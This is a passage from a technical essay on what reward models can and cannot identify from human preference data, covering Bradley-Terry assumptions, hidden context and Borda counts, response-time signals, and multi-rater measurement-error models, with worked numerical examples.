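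The Bradley-Terry model assumes both symmetry and a known distribution. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that leads to it: each response has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases for two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. If that distribution were a standard Gaussian, a 73% preference would mean a gap of about 0.6 instead of 1. The order of the responses would be the same, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only this order if its job is to pick the best response.

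### When some answers divide opinion more than others

A plain, correct explanation may get much the same reaction from everyone, while a joke delights some people and irritates others. Suppose that reactions to A follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $r_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, that reactions to B have mean $r_B$ and standard deviation $s_B$, and that the two are independent. Then

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

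where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. Only the ratio of the gap to the combined noise matters. A gap of 1 with noise of 2 gives a 69% preference, and so does a gap of 5 with noise of 10.

Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the majority still picks the better answer in every pair. But a bigger majority no longer means a bigger gap in value. A gap of 0.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 produces an 84% majority, which is larger than the majority produced by the gap of 5.

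Comparisons alone leave the zero point and scale of these means and spreads open, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two extra questions about each answer can fix them. These anchor questions concern one answer at a time and have different thresholds. For example, a rater might say whether an answer is at least acceptable (threshold $\tau_1$) and whether it is excellent (threshold $\tau_2$). If a share $q_1$ of raters say yes to the lower threshold and a share $q_2$ to the higher one, let $z_1=\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2=\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

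$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

With the thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of raters find an answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent, then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the answer's mean and spread are both 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% still find it excellent, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

The anchor questions alone determine the mean and spread, and comparisons only add precision. But the calculation depends on the noise being Gaussian and on each threshold meaning the same thing throughout. If raters expect more of code than of poetry, "acceptable" marks a different point on the scale for each. Most preference datasets don't include anchor questions, so the researchers generated the labels with other reward models and with language models acting as judges. This improved results on four datasets in which raters often disagreed, but the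 scale came from those models, not the raters.

### Raters who want different things

Noise may also come from differences between raters. Suppose that 60% of raters favour A by 2 and the other 40% favour B by 5, and that each of them follows the Bradley-Terry model. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-5)=0.6\times0.881+0.4\times0.007\approx0.53.$$

The average gap is $0.6\times2-0.4\times5=-0.8$, which favours B. A win counts the same whether the rater cares a little or a lot, so strong preferences have little extra effect on how often each option wins. If the minority favoured B by 50 instead of 5, A's share would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points.

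Very different populations can produce the same 53%.

| Raters | A wins | Average gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| All favour A by 0.125 | 53% | 0.125 |
| 60% favour A by 2, 40% favour B by 5 | 53% | −0.8 |
| 40% favour A by 5, 60% favour B by 1.25 | 53% | 1.25 |

In the last row, most raters prefer B, yet A still wins most comparisons because the raters who prefer B are less consistent.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. If developers train the chatbot on all users' comparisons together, it learns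 to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons whose context is hidden. If raters gave accurate numerical scores instead, ordinary regression would recover the average. The impossibility proof assumes that each rater always picks the option they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to raters whose choice probabilities change continuously with the gap in value between the options, as in the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) contains a related proof that anonymous comparisons identify which way a group leans, but not the source of its disagreement. The 53% above could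 come from a close call or from a deeply divided population.

Shirali and colleagues argue, partly by elimination, that the average is the right target. A rule such as "make the worst-off group as well off as possible" requires comparing the levels of different groups' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward of one group leaves its choices unchanged but may change which group is worst off, so choice data can't determine what the rule recommends. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem, and they see no strong reason to weight people unequally. They also call the choice of rule a social and political question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a few people with extreme preferences can dominate the average.

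### Training on pooled comparisons is a kind of election

Pooled comparisons may not be enough to recover the average, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on them ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats an alternative. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower.

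The reason lies in how developers fit the scores. Write $\hat u(a)$ for the score of answer $a$. With unlimited data and every pair equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores satisfy

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

for every answer. The left side is the total number of wins the scores predict for $a$ if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the total it really gets. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted totals, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by total wins. The scores don't have to reproduce the result against any particular rival.

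This can produce the wrong order even when every majority is right. Take three answers with Gaussian noise, one of which divides opinion sharply.

| Answer | Mean | Spread | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2 | 10 | 54% against solid, 58% against weak | 56% |
| Solid | 1 | 0.5 | 46% against bold, 92% against weak | 69% |
| Weak | 0 | 0.5 | 42% against bold, 8% against solid | 25% |

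The bold answer has the highest mean and beats both rivals, but the reward model ranks the solid answer first because the solid answer beats the weak one so reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible. They also give a condition that prevents it, which is that the noise is independent and identically distributed across all the answers and small differences in perceived value are possible in both directions.

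The Borda count also depends on which answers developers choose to compare. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters value responses A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. B is best, with an average value of 5, compared with 4.5 for A and 4 for C. Suppose that A and B appear equally often as alternatives. B has the higher Borda count when C makes up 2% of the alternatives, but A overtakes it at 4%, and more data would not correct this error. Including C more often helps A because A beats C in 57% of comparisons, while B beats C in only 52%.

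Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they estimated for different groups of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

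Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a Borda count gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters may have in an election. A rater can help a favourite by voting against its main rival at every opportunity, even when the option compared with that rival is worse.

Hidden context can come from the instructions as well as from the raters. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters were asked to choose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

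They then trained models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Responses explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves, so the mixture was detectable even though the models were given no information about it. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, one version preferred the harmful response only 13% of the time. The limits on what comparisons can identify still apply to these models. One version fits a Gaussian mean and spread to each response without anchors, so its scale is arbitrary. However, the scale cancels out of the share of variation explained, because that share is a ratio.

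### What changes if the analyst knows who answered

Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish the three populations that all gave 53%. If a rater's two answers are independent, the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks A both times is 28% when everyone slightly favours A, 47% in the population with the 60–40 split, and 42% in the population where 40% strongly favour A. The more raters differ in how likely they are to pick A, the further this probability rises above 28%.

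Shirali and colleagues build a correction on this idea. They use pairs of judgements by the same person to estimate how much the gap in reward between two responses varies across raters, and adjust the training for it. In a simulation with three types of rater, ordinary training favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured responses with the highest average reward. They prove that most practical estimation methods cannot recover this variation from anonymous data.

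But a second answer is not always enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of repetitions per rater, two populations can produce the same data and have opposite rankings by average value. A rater who picks B ten times out of ten may favour it by 5 or by 50, and that difference can determine which option has the higher average value. Rankings of three or more responses may help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that they can identify the underlying types of preference from limited data per user, whereas comparisons of two responses can't, however many users there are.

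A developer with a representative of every type could ask all of them about every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the unanimous verdicts then reveal the average. Consider a panel of five, in which three people favour A by 2 and two favour B by 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick A})}{P(\text{all pick B})}=e^{2+2+2-5-5}=e^{-4}\approx\frac{1}{55}.$$

The exponent is the sum of the five gaps, or five times the average gap. B therefore wins about 98% of unanimous verdicts, as it should. But only about one panel verdict in 590 would be unanimous, and the rest are discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, a developer must discard such verdicts to train the system directly on the panel's choices and have it converge on the best policy for the average reward. The developer can instead train a separate reward model for each type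 and average their scores, which uses all the data but requires more resources.

The unanimous method was tested on chatbot responses with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Its reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels.

Even with complete records of who answered, we can't tell which option has the higher average value, because choices only show the gap between the options relative to each rater's own noise. The gaps of 2 and 5 assume that every rater has a temperature of 1. If the people who favour B are more consistent, with a temperature of 0.4, they would make the same choices with a gap of 2 instead of 5, and the average would become $0.6\times2-0.4\times2=0.4$ in favour of A.

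### What the speed of a choice reveals

People usually decide faster when the options differ more in value. Psychologists have found this when people judge which of two numbers is larger or which of two colours they prefer, and economists have found it in choices involving risk or delayed payments. People tend to take longest over the decisions that matter least, because it takes longer to discover that two things are nearly equal than to notice that one is clearly better.

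Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to replace the assumption of symmetric noise. They assume that the larger the perceived difference $v$ is on a given occasion, in either direction, the faster the choice. They don't assume anything about how much faster. Let $p$ be the probability that A wins, $F_A(t)$ the share of choices for A that take at most time $t$, and $F_B(t)$ the same for B. If

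$$p\,F_A(t)\ \ge\ (1-p)\,F_B(t)\quad\text{for every } t,$$

then A's average value is at least as high as B's. In other words, whatever time limit the analyst picks, A must have won at least as many of the choices made within it as B.

The proof turns times into sizes. Choices for A within the time limit are those where $v$ is above some number $x$, and choices for B within it are those where $v$ is below $-x$. The condition therefore means that $P(v>x)\ge P(v<-x)$ for every positive $x$. Since the mean of $v$ equals

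$$\int_0^\infty\big[P(v>x)-P(v<-x)\big]\,dx,$$

it can't be negative.

The test is inconclusive for the raters split 60–40. A wins 53% of all comparisons, but most of the strong preferences are for B. The perceived difference exceeds 3 in favour of A in 16% of comparisons, and in favour of B in 36%. If all raters slow down in the same way as the difference shrinks, B wins more than two thirds of the fastest choices, so the test doesn't support A. It can't support B either, because A is ahead when the time limit is long enough. The test can confirm that the option chosen more often has the higher average value, but it can never show that the other option does. To show that B is better on average, the analyst would also need to know how response time depends on the size of the difference.

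If the noise is symmetric, or if choices follow the standard psychological model described below, the test always confirms the right answer. An analyst who believes the noise is symmetric therefore loses nothing by using the test.

With symmetric noise, response times can also rank options that nobody has compared. If people usually choose Z over both X and Y, but take longer when the alternative is X, then X is probably closer to Z and so better than Y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which times to compare. Let $m$ be the true gap between Z and X, and $p$ the probability of choosing Z. By symmetry, the perceived difference is above $2m$ exactly as often as it is below 0, which is $1-p$ of the time. So a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of the choices for Z are at least as fast as a choice with a perceived difference of $2m$. If Z beats X 80% of the time, the relevant time is the 25th percentile of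 response times for choices of Z over X. If Z beats Y 90% of the time, it is the 11th percentile for choices of Z over Y. The option with the longer time is better.

### How much data timing can save

Machine learning researchers have mostly used a more specific model from psychology, the *drift-diffusion model*. A person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better and decides when the total reaches $a$ for one option or $-a$ for the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the gap in reward, $\mu$. This gives

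$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\mu}},\qquad \text{mean decision time}=\frac{a\tanh(a\mu)}{\mu}.$$

Without decision times, this model is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. If choices of A count as 1 and choices of B as −1, dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time gives $\mu/a$.

The formulas show where timing helps. The table uses $a=1$, and its last column gives the number of untimed comparisons needed to estimate the gap as precisely as one timed comparison, on average, in a large sample.

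| Gap | Better option wins | Mean decision time | Untimed comparisons per timed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 7 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Once a preference is strong, people choose the same option almost every time, so it takes many choices to tell a strong preference from a very strong one. Decision time helps because it keeps falling as the preference gets stronger. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a general version of this result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. As the rewards get larger, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially, while the error of their method, which also uses decision times, grows only polynomially.

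Under this model, choices alone identify the gap if $a$ is known, so timing mainly reduces the amount of data needed. If $a$ differs between people, timing also helps identify the gap. A hasty rater with $a=1$ and a gap of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does a cautious rater with $a=2$ and a gap of 0.5, but the cautious rater takes four times as long. An analyst who sees both choices and times can therefore tell a strong preference from a careful decision, if the evidence is equally noisy for both people.

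The practical gains from using response times vary, and many of the tests used simulated times. In *ResponseRank*, a method that learns from the order of response times matched Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data, but a program generated both the choices and the times. Sawarni and colleagues also simulated both, for a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, and their method recovered the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant's real choices and times in three datasets, then simulated further answers. Using the times made it easier to find each participant's best option in all three datasets.

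Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used data from an earlier experiment in which participants chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. They fitted a model to 100 choices and response times from each person, then predicted another 40 choices with an average error rate of 6%, which was better than a model trained on choices alone. Including response times also raised the estimated discount factors, which made the participants look more patient. Even a small error in the discount factor can lead an analyst to infer the wrong objective.

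### Does a slow answer mean a close call?

A rater may be slow because the text is long, because they are tired, or because they read slowly. Comparing two chatbot responses can take minutes, most of it spent reading, whereas many psychology experiments ask about things people can take in at a glance. *ResponseRank* tested response time on real annotations of chatbot responses by 227 crowdworkers and found that it was not a useful signal of preference strength. The paper suggests that the task itself may explain this, since the workers also rated the strength of their preferences and wrote justifications, which added to the recorded time. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a much better guide to preference strength. Training that used it scored 3 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than Bradley-Terry training.

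*ResponseRank* ranks response times only within groups, such as the answers of a single rater, so a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's. In the crowdworker test, the researchers also grouped the comparisons by length, and the times still didn't help.

Another reply is that some of these distortions do little harm. Li and colleagues found that their method worked about as well when they didn't separate the time spent taking in the options from the decision time. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that this extra time may depend on the text, but they designed their method so that a small error in it has only a second-order effect on the estimated reward, which means that halving the error cuts the effect to about a quarter. However, reading time may be most of the total, so the error may not be small.

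The test in *Time Will Tell* compares choices for A with choices for B in the same pair. Both groups have read the same two texts, so a delay that is the same for everyone cancels out. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that random delays don't undermine the test either, if they are independent of the preference and don't systematically reverse the link between speed and strength of preference. But if the people who prefer B happen to read quickly, the fastest choices will be for B even if nobody feels strongly about it. The test also requires many answers about the same pair, while reward-model datasets often have only one per pair.

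Li and colleagues add that crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest tracking their eye movements to filter out unreliable response times. Without this filter, a tired rater who quickly clicks at random would look like someone with strong preferences. Speed can be misleading even when people pay attention. Echenique and colleagues note that in difficult tasks, mistakes are often faster than correct answers, which the basic drift-diffusion model can't explain. And a rater drawn to long answers may choose them quickly. Timing would then make the preference for length look stronger without showing whether the rater values length.

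## Can several unreliable raters stand in for a correct answer?

An analyst who has no correct answers can still compare raters with each other. Economists and psychologists often do something similar when they estimate a student's ability from imperfect test scores. Their results show that three raters can be enough to reveal how accurate each one is, but only if the raters' errors are unrelated. If all three share a bias, they agree more often, and the calculation makes them look more accurate than they are.

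Here the *truth* is the actual quality of an answer, and a *reading* is one rater's judgement of it. The raters all want the same thing, unlike the divided populations that produced the 53% preference.

### One reading, then two

The simplest model treats a reading as the truth plus noise:

$$X = T + e.$$

The error $e$ is *classical* if it is independent of the truth. The definition in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Non-Classical Errors-in-Variables* (2024) also requires it to be independent of the other variables in the analysis. For example, a rater makes classical errors if they score answers one point too high as often as one point too low, for good and bad answers alike.

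These errors cancel out in an average over many raters, but they cause trouble when an analyst treats single readings as the truth. Suppose users' satisfaction rises by $\beta$ for each extra point of quality. If the analyst regresses satisfaction on the readings, the slope converges to

$$\beta\times\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(e)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the analyst finds only half the real effect, because half the variation in the readings is noise that doesn't affect satisfaction.

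An analyst who knew that half the variance was noise could double the slope. But with only one reading per answer, the analyst can't tell how much of the variance is noise. If the readings have a variance of 2, the truth and the noise might each have a variance of 1, or the truth might have 1.5 and the noise 0.5, or there might be no noise.

If each answer is read twice, and the two errors are independent of each other and of the truth, the covariance of the readings equals $\text{Var}(T)$, because only the truth makes them vary together. *Estimation of Nonlinear Models with Measurement Error* (Schennach, 2004) shows how to use one repeated reading to correct for measurement error even when the relationship is nonlinear. Kotlarski's 1965 identity uses two such readings to recover the whole distribution of the truth, not only its variance.

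Both results require the analyst to know how strongly each reading responds to the truth. Raters use scales differently, so one rater may give an extra point for an improvement that earns only half a point from another. The two readings then have two unknown weights, and one covariance can't determine both.

### Three raters and no answer key

Let each rater have their own weight:

$$X_i=\lambda_i T+e_i.$$

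In this one-factor model, the weight $\lambda_i$, called a *loading*, is the correlation between rater $i$'s readings and the truth if the analyst rescales the truth and each rater's readings to have a variance of 1. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance between two raters' readings is the product of their loadings.

Suppose three raters, Dora, Emil and Farah, have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The analyst doesn't know these numbers but can calculate the covariances: 0.48 for Dora and Emil, 0.40 for Dora and Farah, and 0.30 for Emil and Farah. Multiplying Dora's two covariances and dividing by the one that doesn't involve her gives

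$$\frac{(\lambda_D\lambda_E)(\lambda_D\lambda_F)}{\lambda_E\lambda_F}=\lambda_D^2=\frac{0.48\times0.40}{0.30}=0.64,$$

so Dora's loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.36 for Emil and 0.25 for Farah, and therefore loadings of 0.6 and 0.5.

The formula gives only the square of each loading, so loadings of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5 fit equally well, which would mean that all three raters prefer worse answers. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same sign flip when they tried to separate a person's objective from that person's biases. Here too, resolving it requires an assumption from outside the data. It is enough to assume that Dora's readings tend to rise with quality. Emil and Farah must then have positive loadings too, because their readings rise with hers.

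The method also needs all three raters to be reasonably informative. If Farah's loading were 0.05, her covariance with Emil would be only 0.03, and the formula divides by it. An error of 0.01 in that covariance would change the estimate of Dora's squared loading from 0.64 to 0.48 or 0.96.

### A bias that all three share

Now suppose that the raters also like long answers, whatever their quality. Let $B$ be an answer's length, rescaled to have a variance of 1, and suppose that it is independent of quality and has a weight of 0.4 in every rater's readings:

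$$X_i=\lambda_iT+0.4B+e_i.$$

This adds $0.4^2=0.16$ to each covariance, which makes them 0.64, 0.56 and 0.46. The formula now gives Dora a squared loading of $0.64\times0.56/0.46\approx0.78$, and so a loading of 0.88.

| Rater | True loading | Loading from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Emil | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Farah | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Every rater appears more accurate than they are. Three raters with no shared bias and the loadings in the last column would produce exactly the same covariances, so the analyst cannot tell the two situations apart from the data. Estimating the three unknown loadings uses all three covariances, leaving none to check the model against.

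The formula can also underestimate an unbiased rater's loading. Suppose Farah is replaced by Hana, who has a loading of 0.8, like Dora, but doesn't care about length. Hana's covariances with Dora and Emil are 0.64 and 0.48, and Dora's with Emil is still 0.64. The formula gives Dora a loading of 0.92, and Hana and Emil 0.69 each. Hana follows quality as closely as Dora does and much more closely than Emil does, but she agrees with the others less because she doesn't share their bias.

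With a fourth rater, the analyst can estimate Dora's loading from three different trios and check whether the results agree. If the fourth rater has a loading of 0.7 and the usual length bias, the three estimates are 0.883, 0.891 and 0.889. Detecting differences this small would take an enormous number of answers. If each rater's length bias were half their loading instead of a fixed 0.4, the estimates would agree perfectly, however many raters there were. Every covariance would be 1.25 times as large as without the bias, and the raters would behave exactly like unbiased judges of "quality plus half of length".

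Averaging over more raters doesn't help much either. If the raters have an average loading of 0.63 on the truth and share a length bias of 0.4, the correlation between their average rating and the truth levels off at 0.85. With many raters whose errors were unrelated, it would be almost perfect.

Agreement among raters can be hard to interpret. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) fits a one-factor model to six measures of occupations' exposure to AI. Four use language models' ratings of job tasks, all based on the same written criteria. The fifth uses data on the abilities each job requires, and the sixth compares job descriptions with the text of AI patents. The first five had loadings between 0.90 and 0.96, while the patent measure had a loading of 0.07. Ogut and Yin conclude that the patent measure captures a different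 concept and exclude it from their main estimate. That is plausible, but the loadings would look the same if the other five measures shared an error that the patent measure avoided. Outside evidence can help here, and Ogut and Yin also use a survey of how often workers in each occupation say they use AI.

### When raters sort answers into categories

Many raters give labels, such as "good" or "bad", instead of scores. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model for this case in 1979. In their model, each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each label for each true category. The raters' errors are independent given the true category, so if an answer is good, Dora's misjudging it doesn't change the probability that Emil misjudges it too.

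With three raters and two categories, there are seven unknowns: the share of good answers and two error rates for each rater. The raters can give eight combinations of labels, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the data also supply seven independent numbers.

Suppose Dora is right 90% of the time, Emil 80% and Farah 75%, for good and bad answers alike. Dora and Emil agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of the time. Dora and Farah agree 70% of the time, and Emil and Farah 65%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, the same numbers as before. The formula again gives 0.8 for Dora, which is now her accuracy minus her error rate, so she is right 90% of the time.

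Raters who are right 10%, 20% and 25% of the time would agree with each other as often as raters who are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, so the same ratings also fit with "good" and "bad" exchanged. The usual remedy is to assume that raters are right more often than wrong. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment* (2015) lists a version of this assumption, that the measured value is positively correlated with the truth, among those widely used for measurement error.

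This model also gives wrong estimates when raters share a mistake. Suppose one answer in ten is deceptive, equally often among good and bad answers, and all three raters misjudge every deceptive answer but are as accurate as before on the rest. Dora is now right only 81% of the time, but she and the others agree more often, and the formula puts her accuracy at 91%.

### How many raters are enough?

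Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, work out when such models are identified for any number of categories. They rely on a theorem about three-way tables that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. The table here gives the probability of each combination of labels from three raters:

$$P(i,j,k)=\sum_{t}\pi_t\,a_t(i)\,b_t(j)\,c_t(k),$$

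where $\pi_t$ is the share of answers in category $t$, and $a_t(i)$ is the probability that the first rater gives label $i$ to such an answer. The other two raters have $b_t$ and $c_t$.

Kruskal's condition depends on how well each rater distinguishes the categories. A rater's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number $\kappa$ such that, for any $\kappa$ categories, no category's label probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. With $r$ categories, the table determines all the shares and error rates, apart from the names of the categories, if

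$$\kappa_1+\kappa_2+\kappa_3\ \ge\ 2r+2.$$

For two categories, the ranks must add up to 6. A rater who treats good and bad answers differently has a rank of 2, and one who flips a coin has a rank of 1. So three informative raters are enough, but two informative raters and a coin-flipper don't meet the condition.

With three categories the ranks must add up to at least 8, and a rater who can only say "yes" or "no" has a rank of at most 2. Allman and colleagues deal with this by grouping raters. Two yes-or-no raters together can give four pairs of answers, so they can usually distinguish three categories and count as a single rater with a rank of 3. Five raters, grouped as two, two and one, reach $3+3+2=8$. Four raters are not enough, even though they supply 15 independent numbers for 14 unknowns. In an example that Allman and colleagues take from Leo Goodman, the possible distributions fill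 only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of error rates fit the same data.

The grouping result is *generic*, meaning it can fail for some error rates, but these make up zero volume in the space of possible values. Allman and colleagues use this to explain why biologists and others had successfully applied yes-or-no models for decades, despite knowing that the models were not strictly identified.

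Enough raters could even reveal that some answers are deceptive. Five raters like the three above would meet Kruskal's condition for four categories: good and bad answers, each either ordinary or deceptive. But Allman and colleagues assume that the number of categories is known, so the analyst would have to suspect four in advance, and would also have to name them. Every rater approves of the answers in one category, which holds 5% of all answers, and the labels don't show that all of these answers are bad.

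### Errors that depend on the truth

In practice, raters' errors are often non-classical, meaning they vary with an answer's true quality. Raters may avoid the ends of a scale, which makes them too generous to terrible answers and too harsh on excellent ones. They may also rate mediocre answers less consistently than very good ones.

*Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models* (Hu and Schennach, 2008) extends the three-reading idea to these cases and allows the truth to take any value on a continuous scale. *Controlling for Latent Confounding with Triple Proxies* (Deaner, 2023) restates their theorem. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem requires the following.

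1. The three readings are independent of each other once the truth is known.
2. For two of the raters, different distributions of the truth always lead to different distributions of readings. A rater who only reports how unusual an answer is would fail, because very good and very bad answers could get the same readings.
3. For the remaining rater, any change in the truth changes the probabilities of the readings in some way. This rater can give simple yes-or-no labels.
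4. One rater's readings are centred on the truth. Their mean, median or mode, whichever the analyst chooses, equals the truth at every level of quality.

The first three conditions identify the distribution of the truth and of all three readings, but only up to a one-to-one relabelling of the truth. The analyst would know which answers belong together but not which group is better. Deaner can do without the fourth condition because he studies questions such as whether a teaching programme raises students' grades. For that, he needs to compare students of equal ability, and it doesn't matter what number represents each level. But someone who wants to learn which answers people value needs to know how the groups rank.

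If only the ranking matters, a weaker condition may be enough. Deaner cites work by Freyberger (2021) that replaces centring with monotonicity, which roughly means that better answers tend to get higher readings. Under this condition, we can identify whether an answer is at, say, the 90th percentile of quality, but not how much better it is than an answer at the 50th.

In *Functional Estimation under Proxy-Based Full-Law Identification*, Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026) allow several hidden qualities, each with its own three readings. For example, an analyst could have three readings of an answer's accuracy and three of its tone. The accuracy readings must depend on tone only through variables the analyst observes, so a rater who rates an answer as more accurate because it is friendly would break this condition. Naming the hidden values requires a separate assumption, which the analyst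 can drop only if the names don't matter.

### Can the errors be related?

Some recent theorems relax the independence conditions. *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (Hu, 2025) considers three readings that each have several parts, as when three raters each answer several questions about the same response. One rater's errors can be related to each other in any way, so the method still works if Emil is in a bad mood and marks a response down on every question. But errors must not carry over between raters, so Emil's must average zero whatever Dora's and Farah's are. For the same reason, one person who answers three questions doesn't count as three raters.

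Hu's method can also find more than one hidden factor. It multiplies three readings together, one from each rater, and averages the result. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^1_i X^2_u X^3_v\big]=\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^1_{i,l}\,m^2_{u,l}\,m^3_{v,l}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(X^*_l)^3\big],$$

where $X^*_l$ is the $l$-th factor and the $m$'s are the weights on it. The averages form a three-way table like Kruskal's, and the condition for recovering the weights is also the same, with the number of factors $L$ in place of the number of categories. Three raters who each answer four questions can reveal up to five factors.

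This offers a way to deal with the length bias. If Dora, Emil and Farah each answer two questions, and each of them gives length relatively more weight on one question than on the other, then quality and length can be separate factors, and the analyst can recover everyone's weights on both, up to scale. But the theorem identifies the factors only up to their order, so the data don't show which is quality and which is length. The method also needs each factor to have a skewed distribution, because the average cube $\mathbb{E}[(X^*_l)^3]$ of a symmetric factor is zero, and the factor drops out of the equation.

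Ogut and Yin make a different trade. They allow each measure to respond to the truth along its own curve, and accept a range of answers instead of a single one. Their aim is to find the effect $\beta$ of the hidden truth on some outcome $Y$. They divide the measures into two groups, average each group to get $M_1$ and $M_2$, and calculate

$$\beta_{\text{sym}}^2=\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,M_1)\,\text{Cov}(Y,M_2)}{\text{Cov}(M_1,M_2)}.$$

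This is the three-rater formula, with the outcome in Dora's place. If the measures respond in straight lines, it gives $\beta$ exactly, apart from the sign, which comes from the covariances. If they curve, $\beta$ lies within a fraction $\Delta$ of the estimate, where

$$\Delta\approx\tfrac18B^2\big(\kappa_4-1-\kappa_3^2\big).$$

$B$ is the upper limit on how strongly any measure curves relative to its slope, and $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ describe the skewness and tail heaviness of the truth's distribution. For a Gaussian truth, $\Delta$ is $B^2/4$, so $B = 0.4$ gives a margin of about 4%. With four or more measures, the analyst can estimate $B$ from the data.

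Ogut and Yin used 8.9 million survey records from American workers to estimate the change in employment after 2022 for the five AI-exposure measures they kept. The estimate was −0.239, and curvature added a margin equal to only 1.23% of that figure. Sampling error mattered far more, and the full confidence interval ran from −0.419 to −0.064. They present this as a way to reconcile the measures, not as evidence that AI caused the change.

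The theorem assumes less than Dawid and Skene's model does. Each measure's error only has to average zero, whatever the truth and the other errors are. This condition still rules out a shared bias, and in Ogut and Yin's simulations the estimate got worse as the errors became more correlated. Curvature that all the measures share can't be detected either. When Ogut and Yin gave every simulated measure the same curvature, their test found almost none. Their margin therefore covers only the ways the measures differ.

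### Raters who are reliably wrong

A rater who always picks the worse answer is as informative as one who always picks the better answer, provided the analyst knows which is which. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to comparisons. They extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$:

$$P_k(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(A)-R(B))\big).$$

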